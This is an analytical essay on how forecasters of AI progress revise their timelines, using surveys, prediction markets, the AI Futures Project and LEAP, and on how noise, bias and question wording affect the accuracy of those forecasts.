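*Forecasting AI Progress* reports that the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 2058 in a 2016 survey of AI researchers and had not changed significantly in a 2019 survey. The 2023 survey's date was 2047. Sumability's *AI Experts Drastically Accelerate Timeline Predictions for Key Milestones* says this was 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's date, which was therefore 2060.

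The forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence barely moved for six years, then jumped in one year after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The researchers may have underreacted to steady progress and then caught up, or they may have overreacted to one eventful year. The revision test can't distinguish between these explanations until high-level machine intelligence arrives, and even then there would be only one outcome to compare with all the revisions.

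Sumability's summary gives some reason to doubt that the 2023 revisions were all the right size. The dates for specific milestones moved about one year earlier on average, while the date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. The specific milestones were mostly nearer, so they had less room to move. But the date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and that sounds close to full automation, which AI Impacts defines as the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. It is hard to see why the same news should move these two dates by such different amounts.

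Different people also answer each survey, so a change in the date may partly reflect who took part. The 2019 survey avoided this problem by asking some of the 2016 respondents again. Their date moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076, shortly before the big advances in language models. This shift to a later date makes it harder to argue that researchers were simply slow to revise.

The dates also depend partly on the analyst, because fitting a curve to each respondent's answers and combining the curves require judgment (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

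### Metaculus and the prediction markets

Metaculus users can revise their forecasts for the arrival of general AI whenever they like, which gives a more detailed history than an occasional survey. The movement test needs more than the median date, but users enter a whole distribution, so an analyst could run the test on the crowd's probability that general AI will arrive before 2030, for example. That would still give only one path and, once the question resolves, one outcome, even if people revised thousands of times.

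Resolved questions about nearer events are more useful, but Metaculus has too few forecasts on AI benchmarks to establish how well calibrated it is on AI. Its crowd did well on MATH and MMLU in 2022, but its early forecasts for the end of 2025 were too close together and came from very few people.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, provide a much larger comparison. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) studied 353 million trades on the markets Kalshi and Polymarket. A price of 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 is commonly read as a 70% probability. Le estimated a slope between prices and outcomes in log-odds, where a value above 1 means prices are too close to 50 cents. On Kalshi, the average slope was 1.32 when a market had more than a month left and 0.99 in the last hour before it closed.

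The pattern was strongest in politics. By Le's estimate, a political bet priced at 70 cents a week before the market closed had a true chance of about 83%. Short-term weather prices were instead too extreme. None of Le's six categories was AI, so these results only make it plausible that a crowd would be too hesitant about AI events months or years away. A price too close to 50 cents also doesn't show that traders underreacted to any particular piece of news.

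### LEAP's ratings of AI's impact

LEAP has twice asked the same panelists how large AI's impact will be by 2040. They spread their probabilities over the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared answers from the summer of 2025 with those from April and May 2026.

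| Group | First average | Second average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. The larger move would make sense if their initial forecasts were too low, as their forecasts of AI benchmarks often were. But nobody can say before 2040 whether 0.39 was too much or too little.

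The averages also don't show how much participants disagreed about what the events of the intervening nine months meant. About 15% raised their rating by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level. All of them could see the same public events, so some may have overreacted, some may have learned different things, and some may have answered carelessly.

Panelists gave a probability for each level, so the institute could apply the movement test to individual answers. Augenblick and Rabin show that the test works for many possible outcomes at once, by summing movement and uncertainty separately across the outcomes. But hundreds of people revising their forecasts in the same nine months are much less informative than the same number of independent forecasts, because a single surprise could have moved most of them.

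### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The best-documented revisions come from the AI Futures Project. Eli Lifland's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* (2026) lists his forecasts and those of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of his co-authors on *AI 2027*. The table gives the year by which each saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.

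| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Several newspapers made the change look larger than it was by comparing 2027, which had been the team's most likely year, with its new median dates.

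Much of the lengthening came from model revisions and arguments rather than from events. All four of Lifland's revisions between December 2024 and November 2025 came at least partly from a new or corrected version of the team's forecasting model. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 mainly because of an argument by Lifland and a colleague, although he suspected that a recent slowdown in one kind of AI training had made him receptive to it. By November 2025 he also thought that progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

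The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

The forecast dates began to move earlier in spring 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their AGI dates about a year and a half earlier. METR had published new measurements, and both now thought that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half.

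Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how capable AI would have to be to automate coding. He had thought it would need to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three years. He cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, this change alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months.

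In August the team added two ways of forecasting the automation of coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the dates became only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo felt somewhat more confident because all three methods gave him nearly the same answer, though the team acknowledges in a footnote that it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views. The team also clarified that its forecasts now assumed AI development would go as fast as technically possible, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

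Less than three months later, the team moved its dates again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

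In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a leading company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Everyone on the team now expected it in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Many things influenced them, but the METR report mattered most.

If METR's estimate is right, a large revision was the correct response to very surprising evidence. But METR said it would not be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. If 80% of the speed-up was due to AI, the low end would mean that AI was speeding up progress only about 1.2 times. When a measurement is this uncertain, forecasters should normally end up between their old view and the new estimate.

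One of the team's methods kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and put the arrival of the AI researcher in February 2027. Several simpler methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the team's forecast for 2027 doesn't depend only on the method that relies most on METR's figure. However, most of the other methods also extend recent rates of progress or automation.

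The team had lowered its model's estimates of the same speed-up from AI 11 months earlier, which helped push its forecast dates later. A higher estimate then moved the dates earlier. This reversal could be overreaction, but it could equally be a reasonable modeling decision followed by real new evidence.

Kokotajlo's longer history suggests underreaction instead. He moved his AGI date earlier four times between 2018 and 2022, from about 2070 to 2027, then later four times, then earlier three times in 2026. These 11 revisions changed direction only twice. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, two or fewer changes of direction would happen only about 5% of the time. A run of revisions in one direction is a sign of underreaction because the forecaster could have predicted the next revision from the last.

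This calculation treats a 20-year revision the same as a six-month one. The earliest dates are also rough conversions from probabilities, such as the 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 that Kokotajlo entered on Metaculus in 2018. Even a rational forecaster's median date can move predictably, because only changes in the mean date have to be unpredictable.

Lifland's probabilities also rose a lot. In 2021 he gave transformative AI by 2036 a little over a 10% chance, partly because he thought people working on AI safety were biased towards early dates. He raised this to about 20% in July 2022, after badly underestimating progress on MATH and MMLU, and by mid-2024 his median date for AGI was 2035. If we treat transformative AI and AGI as the same event, his probability rose from about 10% to about 50%. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% would reach 50% only about one time in five, so the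 rise is mild evidence that he started too low.

Some revisions have little to do with evidence. One reader, commenting on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* on the online forum LessWrong, placed his own dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After thinking more carefully, he decided he was much closer to Lifland and noted that his views weren't very stable.

### Ajeya Cotra's two rounds

In December 2024, Cotra made forecasts for the end of 2025, and in January 2026 she made a new set for the end of 2026. Her first forecasts were too high on most benchmarks and much too low on revenue, so the second set shows how she responded to her mistakes.

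She didn't become more cautious about benchmarks. In Planned Obsolescence, she predicted that METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The record in January was just under five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by year-end. Her forecast was a reasonable reaction to one year's results, and Epoch AI likewise thinks that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much after overshooting in 2025.

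She barely changed the growth rate she forecast for revenue. Her first forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was about $17 billion, a little under four times the starting figure in the survey. Her forecast for the end of 2026 was $110 billion, about 3.6 times the 2025 result of $30.5 billion. She described this as roughly a fivefold increase, her best guess for the true growth in 2025, but a fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion, so the low forecast may be partly an arithmetic slip. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July 2026, so her forecast will probably be too low again.

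Cotra's largest revision came after a single model release. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, on Planned Obsolescence, that her 24-hour forecast already looked much too low, and guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Her first forecast implied a doubling about every five months. Going from 12 hours to 100 in the remaining ten months would require a doubling every 3.3 months, which is faster than even Kokotajlo's estimate.

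METR's measurement was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra knew this and didn't rely on the 12-hour figure alone. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once, and AI agents elsewhere had done some very clearly specified projects that would take people weeks or months.

A time horizon of 100 hours was also not wildly inconsistent with her first forecast, which gave a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By the same reasoning as before, a probability that starts at 20% can rise to 50% up to two times in five without the forecaster making any mistake. We may never know whether she overreacted, because METR may not have enough long tasks to measure a time horizon that long.

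Over the same weeks, the evidence that more than quadrupled one of her forecasts hardly changed her probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She had said 10% in January, and other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high. After Opus 4.6, 10% seemed about right to her again. She thought research also required judgment and creativity, which AI systems still seemed to lack.

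### Slow to accept a trend, quick to react to a release

Todd's forecasts from early 2025 are the clearest example of underreaction. They were often halfway between the old trend and the faster one that continued. He now thinks he should also have allowed for further acceleration. He says he had corrected his approach by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

Cotra did something similar a year later. If the time horizon had doubled every four months from January 2026, it would have reached about 35 hours by the end of the year. The old trend implied just under 20 hours. Her forecast of 24 hours fell between the two, closer to the old trend. One such forecast can be sensible, but if many forecasters keep choosing a figure between the two trends after the evidence favors the faster one, and their forecasts keep turning out too low, they are underreacting.

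Both examples come from a period when progress followed the faster trend. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same halfway forecasts would have been too high, and anyone who fully accepted the new trend would have appeared to overreact. Todd and Cotra also didn't publish enough repeated forecasts of the same resolved questions to estimate b for either.

The best resolved example of forecasters reacting to a single release suggests overreaction. On FrontierMath, the AI Digest median forecast was about 30 points too low before the o3 announcement and about 10 points too high after it, so it rose by about 40 points when 30 would have been right. However, different people answered before and after, and a single case can't establish a pattern.

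Forecasters could be making both mistakes. In laboratory experiments, people tend to infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. One new model is weak evidence about when AI will match people at everything, but several years of steady exponential improvement are strong evidence about next year's scores.

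## Noise: disagreement, inconsistency and question wording

In 2025 LEAP asked its experts what share of US work hours AI would assist in 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that a quarter of them said 9% or less and another quarter said 30% or more. They had all read the same question and background figures, yet at least one of these groups will be wrong by more than 10 percentage points. Disagreement like this makes the average forecaster less accurate whatever happens in 2030, and the size of the effect can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

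### What disagreement costs

For any single question,

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their mean + variance between them

Suppose five people forecast a benchmark score and the outcome is 70. Their mean forecast is 64.

| Forecast | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 900 | 576 |
| 50 | 400 | 196 |
| 60 | 100 | 16 |
| 75 | 25 | 121 |
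| 95 | 625 | 961 |
| Average | 410 | 374 |

The mean forecast is 6 points too low, so its squared error is 36. Adding the variance of the five people's forecasts, 374, gives their average squared error, 410.

The formula always holds. Each person's error is her difference from the group mean plus the group mean's own error. Squaring this sum gives the two terms in the formula plus twice the product of the two parts. Differences from the mean add up to zero, so the product term disappears when we average over the group.

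The proof holds even if the forecasters are biased. If the outcome had been 20, all five forecasts would have been much too high, with an average squared error of 2,310. The mean forecast would have had a squared error of 44² = 1,936, so the difference would again have been 374.

The mean is guaranteed to beat the average member, but not the best one. When the outcome is 70, for example, the person who forecast 75 does better than the mean. The formula also doesn't hold exactly for medians, although taking medians helped a lot in the XPT.

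The same arithmetic works for probabilities. When LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter gave 30% or less, the median was 60%, and a quarter gave 81% or more. Three experts at exactly 30%, 60% and 81% would have a mean of 57% and a variance of 0.044. If the event happened, their average Brier score would be 0.229 and their mean forecast would score 0.185. If it didn't, the scores would be 0.369 and 0.325. In both cases the difference equals the variance, 0.044.

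An analyst can therefore work out how much disagreement reduces accuracy before a question resolves. But only the part of the disagreement that is unrelated to the outcome is noise, because people can also disagree for good reasons, such as one of them knowing something the others don't.

### Three kinds of noise

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise.

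Level noise occurs when some people's forecasts are generally higher or lower than others'. One forecaster might expect high scores on every AI benchmark while another expects low scores on all of them. The difference between their personal biases is noise in the group's forecasts.

Pattern noise comes from people responding differently to particular questions. A programmer might expect AI to improve quickly at coding and slowly at mathematics, while a mathematician expects the opposite, even though their average forecasts are the same.

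Occasion noise is variation in one person's answers to the same question at different times, without any new evidence. Asked when human-level AI will arrive, someone might say 2032 on Monday and 2035 on Thursday because she happened to think of different examples.

Suppose two people forecast the same three benchmarks.

| Forecaster | Coding | Mathematics | Hacking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
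| Mia | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Noah | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |

The variance between Mia and Noah is 100 for coding, 25 for mathematics and 225 for hacking, which averages 116.7. Mia is 20 points higher on average, so each is 10 points from their shared average, and level noise accounts for 10² = 100. The other 16.7 is pattern noise, because the gap varies, from 10 points for mathematics to 30 for hacking.

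Some of that 16.7 may be occasion noise, because Noah might have said 50 for hacking on another day. The calculation also counts all the disagreement as noise, although Mia may know more about hacking than Noah.

### A model that separates noise from information

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to tell noise from knowledge in forecasts of yes-or-no events. It introduces the idea with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads.

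A forecaster who knows nothing about two fair coin tosses should give a 25% chance that both land heads. If she learns the result of the first toss, she should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Her forecasts now vary, but all the variation comes from what she learned. Their variance is 0.0625, and so is their covariance with the outcome.

Now suppose she also hears the result of an unrelated toss and wrongly believes that she has heard both tosses that count. She says 100% if she hears two heads and 0% otherwise. Her forecasts still average 25%, so she isn't biased, and their covariance with the outcome is still 0.0625. But their variance has risen to 0.1875, and the extra 0.125 is noise.

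On these figures, the noise doubles her expected Brier score from 0.125 to 0.25, which is worse than the 0.1875 she would get by always saying 25%.

In the model, Z* is the sum of every past and future signal that bears on a real event's outcome, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. Z* follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean that depends on how often events of this kind happen.

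Each forecaster sees some of these signals, misses others and picks up some that are irrelevant. Her overall impression is another number, Z, which also follows a bell curve. The model then defines three quantities:

bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information = cov(Z, Z*)

noise = var(Z) − cov(Z, Z*)

Information runs from 0, for a forecaster who knows nothing useful, to 1, for one who could foresee every outcome. Noise has no upper limit. At a noise level of 1, the irrelevant variation in a forecaster's impression equals the relevant variation in all the signals combined.

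The last step turns Z into a probability. The model assumes that forecasters don't realise their impressions are biased or noisy. This assumption is necessary because a forecaster who knew exactly how noisy her impressions were would correct for the noise, and nobody could detect it in her answers.

Satopää and his co-authors fit the model to two groups at once, such as people with and without training. They assume that everyone in a group has the same expected bias, information and noise, and that the events are independent. They estimate how much of the difference between the groups' Brier scores comes from each quantity. Cutting noise may help more after information has improved than before, so they average the results over all six orders in which the three quantities could change.

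The model's definition of noise is broad enough to include overconfidence, which makes forecasts vary more than the outcome justifies. In the coin game, the noisy forecaster has a sensitivity slope of 0.0625 ÷ 0.1875 = 0.33, so the same mistake could look like overreaction in the three-part split of squared error.

### What the model found in a forecasting tournament

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, whose thousands of volunteers took part in a US intelligence agency's geopolitical forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. The project randomly gave some people a tutorial on probability and put some into online teams. It also put each year's superforecasters in their own teams.

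The table shows the model's estimates for forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. The last column is calculated from the paper's estimates of how much each quantity contributed.

| Comparison | Bias | Information | Noise | Brier score | Noise's share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without and with training | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.70 | 0.21 → 0.19 | 89% |
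| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.45 | 0.77 → 0.54 | 0.19 → 0.14 | 45% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.22 → −0.09 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.65 → 0.28 | 0.14 → 0.08 | 51% |

The project designed the tutorial to reduce biases such as overconfidence and the neglect of base rates. The tutorial hardly changed bias as the model defines it, and helped almost entirely by making people's forecasts less noisy. Working in teams also reduced noise, but it reduced bias and gave people more information too.

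Superforecasters had more information than the trained teams and less than half the noise. The paper concludes that they succeeded more through discipline than through unusually clever readings of the news. However, the project chose them for their accuracy, so very noisy forecasters would have had little chance of qualifying.

For most groups, the model estimates that removing all noise would cut the Brier score by about half, roughly twice the reduction from removing all bias. The researchers acknowledge that the noise estimate could include systematic errors that the model fails to describe. As a check, they ran a small experiment in which people predicted the moves of computer programs playing a simple game. One group received more information, another saw randomly altered moves, and a third saw moves altered in only one direction. The model's estimates reflected all three changes.

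### Why AI forecasts may be different

Most groups of forecasters in the tournament overestimated the chance of change, whereas forecasters of AI benchmarks have more often expected too little change. The researchers defined "yes" on every question as a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time. A forecaster with a bias of 0.46 and no other information would have put the chance at about 33%.

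A habit of doubting that anything will change can therefore make forecasts more accurate in geopolitics and less accurate in AI. Superforecasters were the least noisy group in the geopolitical tournament, but in the XPT they did worse than the domain experts on AI capabilities. The XPT result rests on only a handful of questions, but it is consistent with the identity for a single question, in which reducing disagreement does not reduce the error of the group mean.

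The tournament questions also covered much shorter periods than most AI forecasts do. The analysis includes only questions open for no more than 180 days, and its main results are for forecasts made in the last month of each question. Among forecasts made up to 60 days ahead, Satopää and his co-authors found that reducing bias mattered more the further ahead the forecast was made. It isn't safe to extend that pattern to forecasts of AI in 2030, but it gives some reason to expect bias to matter more there.

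The model's assumption that events are independent is also harder to defend for AI. The tournament covered subjects as different as bond yields, Arctic sea ice and the Syrian civil war, and the average correlation between forecasts on different questions was only 0.12. But a single new language model can raise scores on mathematics, coding and reading tests in the same week. According to the paper, the method would need adapting for closely linked events, such as those in economic forecasting.

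The model needs many questions, even when they are independent. Each comparison in the tournament used between 87 and 191 questions, while the XPT has only four resolved questions about AI capabilities.

### How much AI experts disagree

LEAP provides the best measurement of disagreement about AI. On many questions, experts give a range as well as a median, by naming values that they think the outcome has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. The LEAP team fits a curve to each expert's answers and combines all the curves into one wide distribution. It then divides the variance of that distribution into two parts:

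total variance = average variance of each person's curve + variance between the curves' means

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist 10% of work hours and another expects 20%, each with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the mean) of 5 percentage points. The average variance within each expert's forecast is 25. Each expert is 5 points from their shared mean of 15, so the variance between them is also 25. Their own uncertainty and their disagreement therefore contribute equally to the total variance.

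The split among LEAP's experts is close to the one in this example. Across all questions that allow the calculation, each expert's own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variance and disagreement between experts for 51%.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did a similar calculation for forecasts of the US economy by economists, AI company employees and AI policy researchers. Their results vary much more from question to question. The table adds together the parts of their more detailed split.

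| Forecast | Within individuals | Between individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by AI, 2030 (LEAP) | 53% | 47% |
| Self-driving cars' share of ride-hailing trips, 2030 (LEAP) | 53% | 47% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of new drug sales, 2030 (LEAP) | 41% | 59% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2030 (Karger and colleagues) | 84% | 16% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2050 (Karger and colleagues) | 73% | 27% |
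| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 (Karger and colleagues) | 48% | 52% |

Experts probably agree more about GDP growth than about drugs discovered by recent AI methods because they have decades of past GDP figures to start from and no such record for the drugs. Past growth is a weaker guide for forecasts of 2050, and disagreement among experts accounts for more of the variance in those forecasts.

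These percentages don't measure how much of the experts' error is noise. The variance within individuals is the uncertainty they report, and the variance between them may partly reflect real knowledge. The percentages also depend on how confident people are. If the two experts in the example halved their standard deviations to 2.5 points, disagreement's share of the variance would rise from 50% to 80%, even though they would disagree no more than before.

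The size of the disagreement is more useful than the percentage of the variance it accounts for. For the share of work hours that AI will assist in 2030, the combined LEAP distribution has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, so its variance is 484. Disagreement accounts for 47% of this, or about 230, so the means of the experts' individual distributions have a standard deviation of about 15 points. If we treat each mean as that expert's forecast, the experts' squared errors will average about 230 more than the squared error of the group's mean forecast, whatever the actual share turns out to be.

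Karger and colleagues also asked experts for the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and for economic forecasts in each case. Different views about the chance of rapid progress accounted for no more than 0.5% of the total variance in any of the experts' forecasts. The experts disagreed much more about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. Their median forecast of growth for 2030 was 2% after slow progress and 3.5% after rapid progress, so even large differences over the pace of AI had little effect on their overall forecasts.

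The answers also depended on which experts took part. The median economist in this survey gave rapid progress a 10% chance, while the median economist in a shorter version that LEAP ran in February 2026 gave it 20%. The two samples had only 69 and 54 economists, chosen in different ways, and most of the first survey took place several months earlier. News about AI in those months may explain some of the difference, but either survey alone would have given a misleadingly precise picture of what economists think.

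### When the wording changes the answer

The AI Impacts surveys show that the same population of experts can give very different dates when the question changes slightly. In 2023, they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every occupation until 2116.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If people take both definitions literally, the date for occupations should be the same as the date for tasks or earlier, but it was 69 years later. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

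The researchers don't know why forecasts for automating all occupations were later than forecasts for all tasks, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that no major disruption would hold up science. People asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Some people may also have considered physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or may have forecast when employers would use the machines rather than when the machines would be possible.

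The form of the question changes forecasts even when the definition stays the same. Respondents who named years put a 50% chance of machines that can do every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

Adamczewski found the same difference in the raw responses, so the curves that AI Impacts fits to the answers didn't create it. The median respondent put the 50% point 20 years away when asked for a date, but when asked about fixed years gave a 30% chance within 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

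Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from this effect. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that in 2016, both AI experts and ordinary online workers gave later dates when the question fixed the years. AI Impacts doesn't know which version of the question produces more accurate forecasts, so it weights both equally.

The 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023. Wording alone doesn't explain that shift, because even the longer of the 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37. But a reader who compared a fixed-year survey with a fixed-probability survey could easily mistake an effect of wording for a change in experts' views.

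A wording effect can appear as noise or bias, depending on the survey's design. If half of the respondents see one wording and answer 17 years, and the other half see another and answer 34, each answer is 8.5 years from the overall mean, which adds about 72 squared years to the variance between individuals. If everyone sees the same wording, this variance disappears and the whole effect becomes a shift in the group mean, which adding respondents can't remove. A survey with one wording can therefore look less noisy without being more accurate.

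### One question with three readings

A LEAP question about the pace of AI progress had a different problem. The panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. LEAP's first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

The survey asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each description at the end of 2030, not how likely rapid progress was. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) reproduces the exact wording. An expert who expected 23% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" could have had almost any view about the chance of rapid progress.

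*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the online writer titotal, shows that people could have read the question as asking for the chance of rapid progress, the chance that most panelists would choose "rapid", or the share of panelists who would choose it.

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then

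0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

This is her best answer because LEAP scores the question by squared error. If LEAP used absolute error, her best answer would be the more likely of the two shares, 20%. Few people would work this out during a long survey, and the question with its three descriptions took up three and a half pages.

If a panel agreed completely about AI but a confusing question led half of them to answer 23% and half to answer 36%, their answers would have a standard deviation of 6.5 points. The mean would also be 6.5 points higher than their real estimate of the chance of rapid progress, which was 23%, so the question would have produced both noise and bias.

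At least one member of the panel, the superforecaster David Mathers, said afterwards that he had misread the question and answered a different one. The LEAP team also dropped a question about students' use of AI because so many people had misunderstood it.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute chose the unusual wording because people in 2030 may disagree about which description fits best, but it can count the panel's votes and reward those who predicted them. It also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, because several pieces of evidence support each one. titotal accepts both points but would have asked for the chance of rapid progress directly and added a separate question that could be scored. Karger and his co-authors later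 asked for the chance directly.

### Is the disagreement noise or knowledge?

In the coin game, people can disagree without any noise. Suppose one forecaster sees only the first toss, which is heads, and another sees only the second, which is tails. The first correctly says 50% and the second correctly says 0%.

Over many rounds, each forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.125. The mean of their forecasts scores 0.094, and the variance between their forecasts accounts for the remaining 0.031. Their forecasts differ only because they have seen different information. If they shared it, they would know the outcome and score a perfect 0. Averaging their forecasts achieves only a quarter of that improvement.

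AI experts may disagree because they know different things. Someone at an AI company may know about an unreleased model, while an economist may know how long firms took to adopt earlier technologies. Treating such disagreement as noise would discard useful evidence. In the XPT, the domain experts lowered their forecasts of the cost of training AI after talking to superforecasters, but their original forecasts now look more accurate.

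The distribution of answers also looks too orderly to be random error. Adamczewski found that forecasts for the automation of all occupations formed two large clusters for 2080 and 2100, one near 0% and the other near 100%. If people were guessing around a shared estimate, their answers would be more likely to bunch in the middle. The clusters could reflect two opposing theories of AI progress, although the two ways of asking the question may explain some of the gap.

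Professional knowledge doesn't seem to explain most of the disagreement. If it did, people in different professions should give different forecasts, but LEAP found few such differences, and Karger and colleagues found that the gaps between groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group.

In the AI Digest survey, people with short and long timelines predicted near-term benchmark results about equally well. Their disagreement about the long term might still contain information about later events that nobody can check yet.

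The strongest evidence of noise is the effect of question wording. AI Impacts assigned the fixed-year and fixed-probability questions at random, so the two groups should have known about the same amount about AI, and a difference in knowledge can't explain why one group's date was twice as far away as the other's. This shows that some of the variation between answers is unrelated to the future of AI, but it doesn't measure how much noise remains among people who answer the same version.

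A survey could measure occasion noise by asking the same people the same question twice, a few weeks apart, during a quiet period for AI news. Changes in their answers would mostly be occasion noise. The remaining disagreement between people could be lasting noise or knowledge, and only resolved questions could separate the two. If people who gave higher forecasts than the rest tended to do so on questions where the outcome was also high, their disagreement contained information.

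## Why misses in one direction may not prove a lasting bias

In the XPT, superforecasters expected too little progress on all four of the AI capability questions that have resolved. But one better language model can affect the results of all four questions, and in that case the misses are closer to one piece of evidence for bias than to four independent ones.

### One surprise, many questions

Suppose forecasters have no bias, each of their errors has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n errors is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

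σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

The average of m independent errors has a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent questions the n correlated ones are worth:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 20 ÷ 12.4, or about 1.6.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 4 questions | Worth of 20 questions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20 | None |
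| 0.1 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The XPT results look like much weaker evidence of bias once we allow for correlation between the questions. The earlier calculation assumed that the four questions were independent, and gave unbiased superforecasters about a 0.1% chance of such low figures and unbiased domain experts a 4% chance. To include correlation, we can convert each figure to a position on a bell curve. The results were 1.32, 1.46, 0.84 and 2.00 standard deviations above the superforecasters' expectations, an average of 1.40. Without bias, that average would have a mean of zero and a variance of (1 + 3ρ) ÷ 4, where ρ is the correlation between each pair of questions.

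| Correlation | Chance for unbiased superforecasters | Chance for unbiased domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 19% |
| 1 | 8% | 23% |

The top row differs slightly from the earlier figures because it uses another method. With a correlation of 0.6, the domain experts' errors would not be surprising even without a lasting bias, and the superforecasters' errors would be only mildly surprising.

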